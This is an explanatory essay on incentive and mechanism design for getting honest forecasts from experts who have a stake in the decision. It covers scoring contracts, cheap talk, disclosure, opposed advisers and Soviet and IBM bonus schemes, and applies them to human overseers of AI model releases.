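But the firm doesn't learn her forecast. All reports on the same side of the cutoff lead to the same decision and payments, so honesty is optimal but not uniquely so. In practice the firm could skip the numbers and offer her an expansion with a penalty clause. She would accept whether she had a stake of 0.9 and a belief of 20% or a stake of 0.2 and a belief of 90%. A company that wanted the forecast, for example to train a forecasting assistant, would get little from this contract.

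The firm also turns down some expansions that would benefit it and the manager jointly. Their joint gain is 2p − 1 + θ, which is positive for a manager with a belief of 50% and a stake of 0.3. The firm still refuses this expansion because lowering the price for reluctant managers would also lower it for keen ones. If stakes are evenly spread, this makes each expansion worth 1 − θ less to the firm than the joint gain. The remaining value is 2(θ + p − 1), which is positive only when θ + p is above 1.

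*Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024) also asks people for both their preferences and their information, but aims for the decision with the largest joint gain. It extends Clarke and Groves's approach to shared projects by letting payments depend on data that arrive after the decision. In the factory example, the firm could pass its whole result to the manager, paying her 1 if demand is high and charging her 1 if it is low. She would then choose to expand exactly when the joint gain was positive. The firm would be left with nothing unless it could also charge her a fixed fee.

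### What a curved rule costs

The firm's rule can be described by a cutoff c(p), the smallest stake at which the firm expands when the manager's belief is p. In the example, c(p) is the straight line 1 − p, and the firm can leave the least keen manager with a payoff of zero at every belief. Other rules require the firm to leave her more than zero at some beliefs. Cowgill uses "implementation rent" for the smallest average payoff the firm must leave her to make a rule truthful. This rent excludes what keen managers gain from paying less than the expansion is worth to them.

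Rent arises when the cutoff bends upward. Any pair of payments, one for each level of demand, has an expected cost that is a straight line in the manager's belief. She picks the pair with the lowest expected cost, and the minimum of a set of straight lines never bends upward. A cutoff that bends upward requires a price for middling beliefs that is below the average of the prices on either side, so managers on at least one side would claim to be in the middle unless the firm paid them not to. The firm must also pay managers with the same beliefs who don't get the expansion, because paying only those who do would reduce the effective price and move the cutoff.

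In a second version of the example, beliefs range only from 50% to 75%, and more optimistic managers also tend to want the expansion more. The table compares the cutoff that would be best for each belief on its own with the cutoff the firm should use.

| Belief in high demand | Best cutoff at that belief alone | Payoff it must leave the least keen manager | Cutoff the firm should use |
|---|---|---|---|
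| 50% | 0.50 | 0.049 | 0.46 |
| 62.5% | 0.31 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.077 | 0.21 |

The first cutoff curves upward throughout, so the rent equals the average cutoff minus the cutoff at the average belief, which is 13/648, or about 0.020. The rent reduces the rule's value to the firm from 0.300 to 0.280. Replacing the curve with the straight line 23/24 − p removes the rent and lowers the value before rent by only 1/4320, or about 0.0002. If the firm expands, the manager then pays 23/24 when demand is low and receives 1/24 when demand is high. The firm's payoff rises by about 7.1%, and Cowgill proves that no other truthful contract does better, even one that randomises.

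That percentage is a poor measure of the value of her forecast. A firm that ignored demand and expanded for every stake above one-third would earn 0.296, and the best contract adds only 1.17% to that. Every belief in this version favours expansion, so her forecast can do little to improve the decision. When beliefs are spread over the whole range, as in the earlier comparison, using the manager's information raises the firm's earnings by a third, from 1/4 to 1/3.

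Straightening the cutoff is not always best. Cowgill constructs another case in which the best cutoff falls as beliefs rise, then stays flat at the lowest stake. The firm pays rent on the upward bend but still earns more than it would with any rent-free cutoff.

A firm that wanted to decide by the forecast alone would have a much larger problem. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the cutoff falls from 1 to 0 as the belief rises from 45% to 55%, so the stake makes no difference outside this range. The rent on an upward kink above the average belief is the change in slope times the average amount by which beliefs exceed the kink. Here the kink is at 55% and the rent is 10 × 0.101, or about 1.01, which is four times the 0.25 that a free honest forecast would be worth. If the cutoff jumped straight from 1 to 0 at 50%, no finite payment would make the rule truthful.

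The decision must therefore depend partly on what the expert wants. That is tolerable for a factory, because the manager's penalty covers the firm's loss. If an AI developer used such a contract for release decisions, employees who wanted a release more strongly could get one at a higher risk of harm. Their penalties would go to the developer, even though other people might suffer the harm.

### What the contract assumes

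Cowgill assumes that the outcome becomes public whichever decision the principal makes. This holds for the manufacturer, which sells the product either way, but not for a developer that shelves a model, because nobody observes the harm the model would have done. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists remedies that include randomising the decision and scoring the expert on a proxy or on an outcome that is settled before the decision. A developer might ask an overseer to predict the result of an independent safety test and pay her for accuracy even if it shelves the model. This helps only to the extent that the test predicts real harm.

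Some contracts work without the missing outcome. The manager in the factory example pays nothing if the firm does not expand, so the firm has no reason to check demand in that case. Cowgill shows that if every belief leaves some chance of no expansion, contracts with this property exist exactly when the cutoff never bends upward. In principle, a developer could use a similar contract for releases that penalizes the overseer if she supports a release and serious harm follows.

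Often the principal wants to know a rate but can check only a few cases. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a regulator that asks a drug company what share of patients its drug helps, but can run only a small trial itself. The regulator can get an honest average estimate with one patient by applying the squared-error rule to whether the drug works on that patient. With two patients, it can also elicit the variance, which measures how unsure the company is. No finite number of patients is enough to elicit the median or the most likely value. By the same reasoning, a developer that can check one randomly chosen answer can pay an expert for an honest estimate of a model's error rate, but must check a second answer to elicit the expert's uncertainty. Azrieli and colleagues scale up the payment to address the company's interest in a favourable study,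 but this does not cancel a stake in the decision.

The contract also relies on payments that the firm can enforce. Cowgill places no limit on what an expert may have to pay, and notes that a limit could change both the rent and the best rule. An annotator on an hourly wage could not pay a penalty close to the damage a bad model might do.

The firm needs to know how stakes are distributed to choose the most profitable rule, but not to keep the manager honest. A penalty of 1 after low demand gives her no reason to lie under any distribution, so a firm that guesses the distribution wrong only loses some profit. The assumption that her stake is the same in both outcomes is harder to relax for AI companies. An employee with shares may gain a lot from a release that goes well and lose from one that causes a scandal, so a single number does not describe her stake.

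### When approximate honesty is enough

The impossibility result concerns exact honesty, and it applies even if the two possible stakes are 0.500 and 0.501. But Boutilier's bounds show that if the principal knows the stake to within a narrow range, both the lies and the damage they do are small.

In the factory example, suppose the firm asks only for the forecast, charges the manager 0.5 whenever it expands, and pays her a squared-error score of at most 1. Beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so an honest forecast is worth 0.25 to the firm before it pays for the score. If stakes are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, her lies cost the firm 0.025 on average, a tenth of that value. If stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, her lies cost it about 0.19 on average, which leaves about a quarter of the value.

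A principal that can estimate the stake fairly well is therefore better off asking for the forecast and tolerating a few small lies near the threshold, especially since a forecast is more informative than a yes or no. The joint contract is more useful when the stake could be almost anything and the expert can afford the penalties.

### Declaring an interest

In Cowgill's contract, a manager who claims a larger stake is more likely to get the expansion, but must accept the penalty that comes with it. The declarations of interest that many organisations ask for carry no such penalty, so a manager can distort them as she can any other report. If the firm gives less weight to managers who admit to a strong interest, a keen manager will say she hardly cares.

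Using the declaration to set compensation can make the forecast worse. Suppose the company asks the sales representative what a raised quota would cost her and promises to refund that amount. The true cost is $30 but she says $70, so she gains $40 each time the company raises her quota. With an accuracy payment of up to $1,000, she will overstate any belief between 30% and 50% to push her forecast over the threshold. Before the company asked about her stake, she had reason to understate her forecast.

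Declarations are more useful when the company can check them. Share registers and employment contracts can narrow the range of possible stakes, which makes an approximate compensation rule more accurate. These records don't show how much an overseer cares about a promotion or about the team that built the model.

Even a truthful declaration of a stake can leave the principal with worse advice. *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarasz, 2008) compares a rule that reveals an expert's bias with one that lets her keep it private, in a setting where she only gives advice and no payment depends on it. In many of the cases studied, both she and the decision maker are better off without disclosure. Hiding the bias lets a strongly biased expert communicate more precisely, and if experts may be biased in different directions, it can help the less biased ones too. A developer that requires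 overseers to disclose their shareholdings would do better to use the information to adjust their pay than to rely on disclosure alone to improve their advice.

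## Theory: learning from interested experts without paying for accuracy

A company can pay for accuracy only if it eventually learns the right answer, and for much of the feedback on AI output it never does. Suppose the sales representative's assistant also drafts letters to customers, and the company asks her what share of the drafts a person should check before they go out. She knows how often the drafts go wrong and how much the mistakes matter, because she uses the assistant every day. But nothing that happens later will show whether 40% or 45% was the right answer. She also has a stake in the answer, since checking letters is part of her job.

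### What survives when talk is free

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a decision maker can learn from cheap talk when she knows which way the expert is biased. They found that the expert in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (The original proof contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, put right without changing the theorem.)

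A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare covers the simplest case, in which the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision maker wants her decision to match the truth, while the expert wants it to equal the truth plus a fixed bias b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and the one that side wanted. Here the truth is the share of drafts the company ought to check, and the representative would always like it to check 5 percentage points more, so b is 0.05.

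She can't credibly report an exact figure, because she would add 5 points, and another 5 if the company corrected for that. But she can credibly give one of three rough answers: "few" if the truth is below about 13%, "some" if it is between 13% and 47%, and "most" if it is higher. The company then knows only the range, so it checks a share equal to the range's midpoint, which is about 7%, 30% or 73%.

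To see why she picks the right range, suppose the truth is at the first cutoff, 13.3%. She wants the company to check 18.3%. Saying "few" gets her 6.7% and saying "some" gets her 30%, both 11.7 points from what she wants, so she doesn't mind which she says. If the truth is 12%, she wants 17%, and "few" gets her closer. If the truth is 15%, she wants 20%, and "some" gets her closer.

In general, if a is a cutoff and y₁ and y₂ are the decisions on either side of it, then

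a + b = (y₁ + y₂)/2.

Because the decisions are midpoints, this makes each range 4b longer than the one below it, or 20 points in the example. If the ranges were equal, someone at the cutoff would always choose the upper one. Lengthening the upper range raises its midpoint until it overshoots what that person wants by as much as the lower midpoint falls short. The three ranges are about 13, 33 and 53 points long. Four ranges would need more than 0 + 20 + 40 + 60 = 120 points, but there are only 100.

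The same arithmetic gives the limits for other biases. The last column is the square root of the company's mean squared error.

| Bias, in points | Most answers she can credibly give | Cutoffs | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2%, 9%, 19%, 33%, 51%, 74% | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 13%, 47% | 13 |
| 10 | 2 | 30% | 18 |
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 25 |
| 25 or more | 1 | none | 29 |

With a bias of 25 points or more, the company learns nothing. Even with a smaller bias, the table gives only the best case, because the company could also ignore whatever the expert says, and then she would have no reason to say anything meaningful. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides would prefer the version with the most ranges before the expert learns the truth.

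The representative doesn't gain from being vague. The company knows how she talks, so its decisions are right on average, and its errors hurt her too. If she could commit to giving the exact figure, the company would always check 5 points less than she wanted, whereas now it typically misses what she wants by about 14 points.

A company that asks this overseer for a rating from 0 to 100 therefore learns no more than if it had offered her three options. It learns that much only because she wants more checking when more is needed. An employee who wants a model released however risky it is resembles the job applicant in the MIT lecture, who will say she is a good worker whether or not she is, so no rating scale can make the employee's opinion informative.

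### Evidence that she can withhold but not fake

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theory about direct communication into work on cheap talk and work on verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold information but can't lie. The paper itself studies the case in between, where people can lie at a cost. The prospects for learning from an interested expert are much better with verifiable disclosure, even if the expert's bias is extreme.

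*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or understate the number, but buyers can count the apples afterwards, so he can't overstate it. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, so he does best by stating the true number.

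The same reasoning applies to an employee who wants a model released and has its safety test score, on a scale from 0 to 100. She can show the company the official record or keep quiet. If the company treated silence as an average score of 50, everyone with more than 50 would show the record. Silence would then mean a score below 50, or 25 on average, so everyone with more than 25 would show it too. This continues until everyone with a score above zero has a reason to show the record. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, obtains the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product, provided that communication is free and the buyer can tell when he is holding something back.

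That last condition often fails. If the company doesn't know whether the employee ran the test, her silence could mean that she has a bad score or no score at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she ran it, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. She then hides any score below 41, and the company, which can't tell whether she is hiding a score or has none, treats silence as a score of 41. If the chance that she ran the test is 90%, she still hides scores below 24.

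The burden of disclosure matters in a similar way. If showing the record is enough trouble to offset a ten-point gain in the score, for instance because she has to get it past the legal department, she will hide any score below 20. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that when disclosure is burdensome, a decision maker can end up worse off by asking more experts. Each expert expects the others' evidence to bring the decision maker closer to the truth anyway, so she has less reason to disclose her own.

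The company also has to know which way she is biased, or it can't tell whether a missing result was good or bad. A worker afraid of being replaced might hide a test that the model passed, while a colleague with shares might hide one that it failed.

Finally, someone has to be able to check the claim. Grossman contrasts a doctor's class standing, which a patient can look up, with the claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. For qualities that are hard to verify, he proposes a warranty against something buyers can easily observe, such as a car breaking down. But a warranty, like a scoring rule, needs an observable outcome.

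### Leaving the verdict to someone else

The claim "The assistant is ready for customers" is like the doctor's, whereas anybody with the price list can check the claim "This draft quotes last year's price." A company that has to rely on an interested overseer should therefore ask her for facts that others can check, and have somebody with no stake decide what those facts imply.

For the letters, the company could draw 50 drafts at random and ask the representative to mark every error and explain what is wrong with it. Her wish for more checking helps here, because it gives her a reason to look hard. A colleague can confirm each error, and someone outside the sales team can decide how much checking the errors justify. The company should choose the drafts itself, because the representative could otherwise hand over 50 real errors without mentioning the thousands of drafts that were fine.

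An employee who wants a model released has the opposite motive and may overlook errors. The theory of disclosure suggests making her omissions visible. For example, the developer could list the tests before anyone runs them and require a result for each. If the list has ten tests and she reports eight, the decision-maker can assume the worst about the other two. This roughly meets Milgrom's condition for full disclosure, and it costs little compared with the payments needed to cancel a large stake.

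This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the person giving the verdict must understand the evidence. An outsider can't tell from a list of 50 errors which of them would lose a customer, and if he asks the representative, he is relying on cheap talk again. Second, the list of tests covers only the problems that somebody thought of. An employee who suspects a flaw that none of the tests would reveal can keep it to herself, and nobody will notice the omission.

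### Experts who want opposite things

If the company has to rely on opinions, it can ask a second person with the opposite bias. Suppose a finance manager knows the drafts as well as the representative does, but always wants the company to check 5 points less than it should. The representative proposes a figure first, and the manager hears it. The company adopts hers unless he proposes one at least 10 points lower, in which case it adopts his.

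Suppose the truth is 40%, she would like 45%, and the manager would like 35%. If she says 40%, he could object and get 30%, but that is no closer to 35%, so he lets her figure stand. If she says 43%, he proposes 33%, and if she says 50%, he proposes 35%. Both are much further from 45% than 40% is, so she does best by telling the truth.

The scheme fails near zero. When the true share is 4%, she can safely say 9%, because the manager can't propose a share below zero. The company can respond by treating every figure below 10% as "below 10%". It then learns the exact share whenever that share is 10% or more, and its typical error falls from 13 points to about 1.

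In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) prove more generally that two experts who speak in turn never reveal everything they know, but that consulting both always helps if their biases are opposed and at least one of them isn't an extremist. Two extremists reveal nothing, separately or together. The published version (2001) adds that a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal may bring out the whole truth.

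If both experts lean the same way, the company learns no more from consulting both than from listening to the less biased one alone. Averaging their answers doesn't help, because each expert knows the exact truth and there is no noise to remove. Krishna and Morgan note that the company would, however, gain from combining the answers if neither expert knew about the other. That is hard to keep secret in an office where people talk to each other.

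Which experts to choose also depends on whether the company can commit in advance to how it will use their advice. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that a company that can commit may benefit from a second expert who is just as biased as the first, and prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones. Without commitment, the case for experts with opposite biases seems fairly robust. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-free equilibria in cheap talk games*, considers only outcomes that don't require the parties to coordinate their expectations. He finds that the company can't learn everything, but it still makes sense to consult people with small, opposite biases.

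The experts don't need to be direct opponents if the decision has several parts. Suppose the company must also decide how long the letters should be. The representative wants more checking and a copywriter wants longer letters, but neither cares about the other's issue. If both know the right answer to both questions, the company can ask each about the one they have no stake in. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proves that with several dimensions and more than one expert, full revelation is generally possible however large the conflict of interest.

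This approach also works for less convenient biases if the company chooses a suitable question. An expert who wants more checking and longer letters equally has no stake in the difference between the two, so the company can ask her about that difference and get the rest from someone else. Asking authors to rank their own papers for peer review uses a related idea, since an author who wants all her papers accepted may have little reason to lie about which is best.

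A second expert is essential here. Levy and Razin show in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that when the conflict is large, a single expert can influence a decision with several parts only under assumptions that fail if changed slightly. The representative's answer about length may also change how much checking the company thinks the letters need, and she has a stake in that. Once the copywriter has settled how much checking is needed, the representative's answer affects only the length.

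All of these schemes need experts who know the same things and act separately. A finance manager who has never read the drafts can't tell whether 43% is an exaggeration, and a representative who realises this can exaggerate freely. The manager might also let the representative's figure pass in return for a favour. Raters can make the same sort of deal under peer prediction, which pays them for how well their reports predict or match other raters'.

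Working for the same employer can also give opponents the same bias. A safety researcher and a product manager may argue about a model every week, but if both hold shares that will rise when the model is released, both lean toward releasing it.

### Paid advocates

The experts discussed so far already know the truth. Often someone has to search for it, and opposed interests can help with that too. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argue in *Advocates* (1999) that it can be cheaper to pay two people to argue opposite sides than to pay one neutral person to investigate both. They assume that the principal can't observe how hard anyone searches and can base pay only on the decision.

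Suppose a company is deciding whether to change how many drafts it checks. There may be evidence for checking more and evidence for checking less, and if both turn up, they cancel out and nothing changes. Searching for either kind costs $100 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. If the company promises one investigator a bonus whenever it makes a change, a single search gives her a 40% chance of earning it. Searching on both sides gives her a 48% chance, because she earns nothing if she finds both kinds of evidence. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $1,250 to cover her effort. The company then expects to pay $600 for $200 worth of work. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would persuade her to do both.

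Now suppose the company hires two advocates and pays each only if the decision goes her way. With both searching, each has a 24% chance of being the only one to find anything, so a bonus of about $417 is enough, and the company expects to pay $200 in total. An advocate will hide evidence that hurts her side, but her opponent is looking for it. A neutral investigator who finds evidence on both sides can hide the evidence for one side and collect her bonus, because she has no opponent looking for it.

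The advantage depends on the restriction on pay. If the company can pay for each piece of evidence or check how thoroughly somebody has searched, one investigator may do just as well. The advocates can also collude. When both search, their bonuses only just cover their effort. If one agrees to do nothing, the company hears only one side, but the other advocate's chance of a bonus rises to 40% and the two have about $67 to share.

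Stakes in the decision itself can be a bigger problem. If a developer pays an employee to argue against releasing a model, but her shares would gain more from the release than she would earn by winning the argument, she is better off losing.

That suggests using outside critics, who usually know the model less well and depend on the developer for access. Their skill affects what the developer can conclude when they find nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw. If a critic would find an existing flaw 80% of the time and she finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 17%. If she would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%. A judge who treats the two critics alike will approve models that he should have held back.

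## Bonus schemes that ask workers to set their own targets

The sales representative lowers her forecast because of the company's bonus formula, so the company could try a better one. The Soviet Union tried this with its state enterprises in 1971, and IBM had done the same with its salespeople in Brazil by 1978. Both tied the bonus to a target that people chose for themselves.

### Why quotas produce low forecasts

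A salesperson in a poor territory may work hard and still sell little. Chen (2005) explains in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* that companies therefore like to pay her for the percentage of a quota she achieves, with the quota reflecting what the territory could yield. But only she really knows that figure, so she has the same reason to forecast low as the representative with the hospital order. If she expects to sell 1,000 units and earns $40 for each unit above her quota, getting the quota set at 900 instead of 1,000 earns her an extra $4,000. Managers call this sandbagging, and the 100-unit gap between her expected sales and her quota is her slack.

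One remedy is to stop tying pay to targets. Jensen (2003) recommends pay that rises at a constant rate with results, because nobody then gains by lying about a target. He believes that fixing the problems of target systems could sometimes raise productivity by 50–100%, though he concedes that the evidence on what those systems cost is limited.

A constant commission still gives the representative no reason to mention the hospital order. That matters if the company has to manufacture the goods before the orders arrive. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) makes the same point about a planned economy, where factories depend on one another for parts. A shortage of parts can be a disaster and surplus parts are practically worthless, so planners need to know in advance roughly what each factory will produce.

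### The Soviet bonus reform

Weitzman describes a scheme with three stages. First, the planners give a factory a tentative target, a bonus for meeting it, and three rates called α, β and γ. Next, the manager chooses her own target, and the planned bonus rises or falls by β for each unit she adds or takes off. Finally, the factory produces what it can, and the manager gains α for each unit above her chosen target or loses γ for each unit below it.

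If the tentative target is t₀ with a bonus of B₀, her own target is t and the result is y, she receives

A worker's bonus is B₀ + β(t − t₀) + α(y − t) if she meets her target, and B₀ + β(t − t₀) − γ(t − y) if she misses it.

The scheme works only if α < β < γ. The Soviet instructions required α to be at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it. A manager who knows exactly what she will produce then does best to promise that amount. Promising one unit less costs her β and earns back only α, while promising one unit more earns β but costs γ.

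A manager who is unsure has to weigh those losses by their chances. Let m be the chance that she misses her target. Raising the target by one unit earns her β for certain. It costs her α if she would have beaten the target anyway, because one unit no longer counts as extra, and γ if she falls short. She should keep raising it until the gain equals the expected cost:

β = (1 − m)α + mγ, which gives m = (β − α)/(γ − α).

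Suppose the sales representative's company adopts the scheme with rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, in hundreds of dollars per unit. Then m is 0.2/0.4, or 50%, so she should promise the median, the figure she is equally likely to beat or miss. If her sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100, she should promise 1,000. The table uses a tentative target of 900.

| Her promise | Chance of missing it | Expected bonus above the tentative one |
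|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2% | −$34 |
| 900 | 16% | $1,667 |
| 950 | 31% | $2,209 |
| 1,000 | 50% | $2,404 |
| 1,050 | 69% | $2,209 |
| 1,100 | 84% | $1,667 |

She loses β − α for each unit by which her promise was too low and γ − β for each unit by which it was too high, compared with promising exactly what she ends up selling. The scheme is therefore related to the proper scoring rules used for probabilities, but it elicits a percentile, which the company can choose. If it raises the penalty for shortfalls to $100 a unit, m falls to 25% and she promises about 933.

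Weitzman recommends basing β on the value to the economy of a unit promised in advance, α on the value of one that arrives unexpectedly, and γ on the harm done when a promised unit doesn't arrive. The penalty γ should therefore be high for raw materials that many other factories need. He found no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set these rates.

The tentative target does not appear in the formula for m, so a badly chosen one changes her pay without affecting what she promises. But it gives her something new to bargain over, because she gains $40 for each unit she persuades the company to take off it, whatever she promises afterwards. The company therefore has to set the tentative target without relying on what she tells it.

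Weitzman thought the reform a clever innovation but could say little about its effects, beyond sporadic reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding or applying it. Conn later observed, in a 1979 paper cited in *Motivational and Information Aspects of the Reward Systems* (Wang, 1993), that Soviet managers mostly kept the target the planners had proposed. The managers may have feared for their careers if they lowered it, and disliked the risk and work of raising it. The planners may also have built the expected increases into their proposals. Whatever the reason, a manager who keeps the proposed target tells the planners very little. An earlier reform, announced in 1965, had also paid more for an ambitious plan than for beating a modest one, but firms kept adopting slack plans.

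### Gonik's scheme at IBM Brazil

In a 1978 *Harvard Business Review* article, J. Gonik described a similar scheme for salespeople. He wanted to pay them for their sales, reward effort in difficult territories, and get fresh information from the field. The company sets a quota for each territory, and the salesperson forecasts her sales. Her bonus depends on the ratio of her forecast to the quota and the ratio of her actual sales to the quota.

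She can read her bonus off the grid below, which shows it as a percentage of what she earns if the quota, forecast and sales are all equal. The rates are in the same proportions as in the earlier example.

| Actual sales, as % of quota | Forecast 50% | Forecast 100% | Forecast 150% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 100% | 75 | 100 | 75 |
| 150% | 100 | 125 | 150 |

In each row, the bonus is highest for the forecast that came true. In each column, the bonus rises with sales, so a salesperson still gains by selling more after she has submitted her forecast. Dividing by the quota lets the company use one grid everywhere, since someone in a poor territory can earn the full bonus on lower sales.

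There is little published evidence that this worked. Chen reports that the scheme succeeded in Brazil "according to Gonik", who had proposed and implemented it himself. Decades later, Cheng, in *Combining Company's Objectives and Forecast under the Soviet Incentive System*, still gives IBM Brazil as the classic example and says that practical cases are rare in the literature. Cheng attributes this to the academic work becoming too complicated for businesses to try. Firms may also have tried such schemes and dropped them without anyone writing it up.

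### Letting the representative choose her pay plan

Chen compares Gonik's scheme with a menu of linear contracts, in which the company offers a sales representative several combinations of salary and commission and learns about the market from her choice. A representative who expects a strong market will accept a lower salary for a higher commission.

In his model, sales are the sum of the market's strength, the representative's effort and random noise. The market is either strong or weak, and only the representative knows which. Effort of a costs her a²/2, so she chooses effort c when her commission rate is c. She also dislikes risk. The company has to decide how much to produce before it sees demand, so her information would help it plan production as well as set her pay.

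Suppose the two markets are equally likely and the strong one adds 3 units to sales while the weak one adds 2. With moderate risk aversion and noise (0.5 each in Chen's units), the best menu contains a commission of about 89% for the strong market and a flat salary for the weak one, which gives the salesperson no reason to make any effort in the weak market.

A commission in the weak market would be expensive. If the weak-market plan paid 30%, a representative in the strong market could choose it and collect 30% of the additional unit she gets from the market without extra effort. To stop her, the company would have to pay her that much more under the strong-market plan. In this example, the higher pay in the strong market would cancel out any profit from more effort in the weak one.

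Gonik's scheme cannot make that distinction. The rate β, which the salesperson earns on sales she correctly forecast, determines her effort in both markets. If the company raises β to motivate her in a strong market, it also pays for more effort in the weak market, plus the extra amount that goes with it. Lowering β reduces her effort in the strong market, where it is most worth paying for.

Chen calculated profits for 81 combinations of market strength, noise, risk aversion and production cost. Gonik's scheme earned 4.27% less than the menu of contracts on average. A single commission contract, which tells the company nothing about the market, earned 3.97% less than Gonik's scheme. Even the menu earned 8.82% less than the company could have made by observing the market and the salesperson's effort directly.

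These figures don't settle which scheme a company should use. Chen points out that changing the operating costs in the model can make the percentage gaps as large or small as one likes. In all 81 cases, the two markets are equally likely and differ by at least one unit, so his formula always sets the weak-market commission to zero, which few sales managers would want to offer. *Compensation Schemes for Salespersons Who Forecast Demand* adds that Chen never claims his menu beats every possible scheme and leaves out differences in how well salespeople forecast.

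Gonik's scheme is also simpler to run. For each new territory, the company adds only a quota, whereas a menu needs a salary and a commission rate for every market condition the territory might have. The menu's profit advantage of around 4% in a model with one territory and two market conditions could easily disappear in a company with fifty territories.

### Caution and extra effort

Weitzman's formula assumes that the representative cares only about her average bonus. If she dislikes risk, she will promise less than the formula implies, because a missed target hurts most when her bonus is already low. A company that used the rates in the example without knowing how cautious she was could conclude only that her chance of missing was 50% or less. In Chen's model this does little harm, because caution shifts her forecast by the same amount in both markets and the company knows her attitude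 to risk, so it can add the difference back. A real company would have to guess her attitude to risk, and would find it hard to tell caution from sandbagging.

Being able to work harder, by contrast, raises the representative's target. Suppose one more sale takes $50 worth of effort. She won't make that effort to earn $20 for a unit above her target, but she will make it to avoid a $60 penalty for a unit below it. Weitzman shows that she then chooses her target as if the penalty were $50. In the example, m becomes 20/30, so she sets a target of about 1,043. She would miss it two times in three without extra effort, but she works harder to make up any shortfall.

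The planners like this because they can count on the promised amount, but it is less helpful to a company that wants to know how strong the market is. Two-thirds of the time, sales will be exactly 1,043, and an analyst who compared forecasts with results would think she forecasts remarkably well. An AI system trained on those results would overestimate what the territory yields without the extra work.

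### When good results raise later targets

Planners often base next year's target on this year's performance. Workers who expect this do less now to keep the next target low, which economists call the ratchet effect. This is a separate problem from sandbagging, in which workers understate what they can do.

Weitzman measured the effect in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980). As Wang sets out the model, a worker earns b for each unit above her target, and the planners raise the next target by a share λ of the excess. An extra unit today therefore makes every later target harder, by an amount that gradually fades. If she discounts the future at a rate of i per period, the unit is really worth

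b/(1 + λ/i).

With a bonus of $40, a λ of one-half and a discount rate of 10% a year, an extra unit is worth $6.67 to her. If she expects to leave soon and her discount rate is 100%, it is worth $26.67. So the workers the company most wants to keep have the least incentive to perform well now.

The Soviet reform tried to limit this by fixing the tentative targets and rates at the start of each five-year plan. Weitzman thought the longer delay eased the problem considerably but did not remove it. But the instructions contained vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary situations, and the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonuses between enterprises. Grigoriadis says flatly in lecture slides that raising one's own target, known as counter-planning, did not work because of the ratchet effect.

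Theorists disagree more about what planners can promise than about whether to revise targets. Holmstrom (1982) analysed the Soviet revision procedure in *Design of Incentive Schemes and the New Soviet Incentive Model*. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, report that he showed the procedure generally does better than a fixed target, provided the planners commit to the whole scheme in advance. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole doubt that planners can usually make that commitment.

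Their own model has two periods and a firm that may be efficient or inefficient. If the firm reveals in the first period that it is efficient, the planners set second-period terms that leave it no profit, whereas it keeps some profit if they take it to be inefficient. The planners therefore have to pay an efficient firm in advance to reveal itself, typically through a first-period bonus rate at least as high as they would choose if there were no second period. Sometimes they do better by offering first-period terms so poor that an inefficient firm stops producing, because an efficient firm can then no longer hide by imitating it.

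*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found a substantial ratchet effect in laboratory experiments, but it nearly vanished when the experimenters introduced a competitive labour market. A company can also reduce the effect by basing a worker's target partly on other people's results, so that an extra sale has less effect on the seller's own next target. IESE (2015) describes a five-year study of a travel company with hundreds of branches, in which targets worked best when they took account of how employees in similar roles had done.

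### Divisions competing for one budget

Companies give more staff or equipment to divisions that promise more, but the bonus schemes assume that a forecast doesn't affect the forecaster's resources. Wang reviews several papers showing that managers may then stop forecasting honestly under the Soviet scheme. A manager who exaggerates what her factory could do with more machinery may get it. Even if the factory misses the inflated target, the extra output can be worth more to her than she loses from the penalty.

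Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, looked for pay rules that would make the managers of a conglomerate's subunits report accurately to its head. The idea is the same as in the irrigation scheme for farmers, but applied inside a firm. In Groves and Loeb's (1979) version, from *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm*, headquarters treats every report as true and chooses the option that looks best for total profit. It then judges each manager on her own division's profit, minus whatever the other divisions lost, according to their reports, because her report changed the decision.

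For example, headquarters might have one marketing budget to give to the North, South or West division. The budget would add $50,000 to North's profit, $40,000 to South's or $30,000 to West's. If everyone is honest, North gets the budget and headquarters deducts $40,000 from North's result, which is the profit South would have made with the budget. North's manager is $10,000 ahead. If South's manager claims $60,000, she wins the budget and earns $40,000 with it, but the deduction is $50,000, so she loses $10,000. North's manager can't reduce her own deduction by changing her figure, and if she reports less than $40,000 she loses the budget. Each manager does best by telling the truth, whatever the others say.

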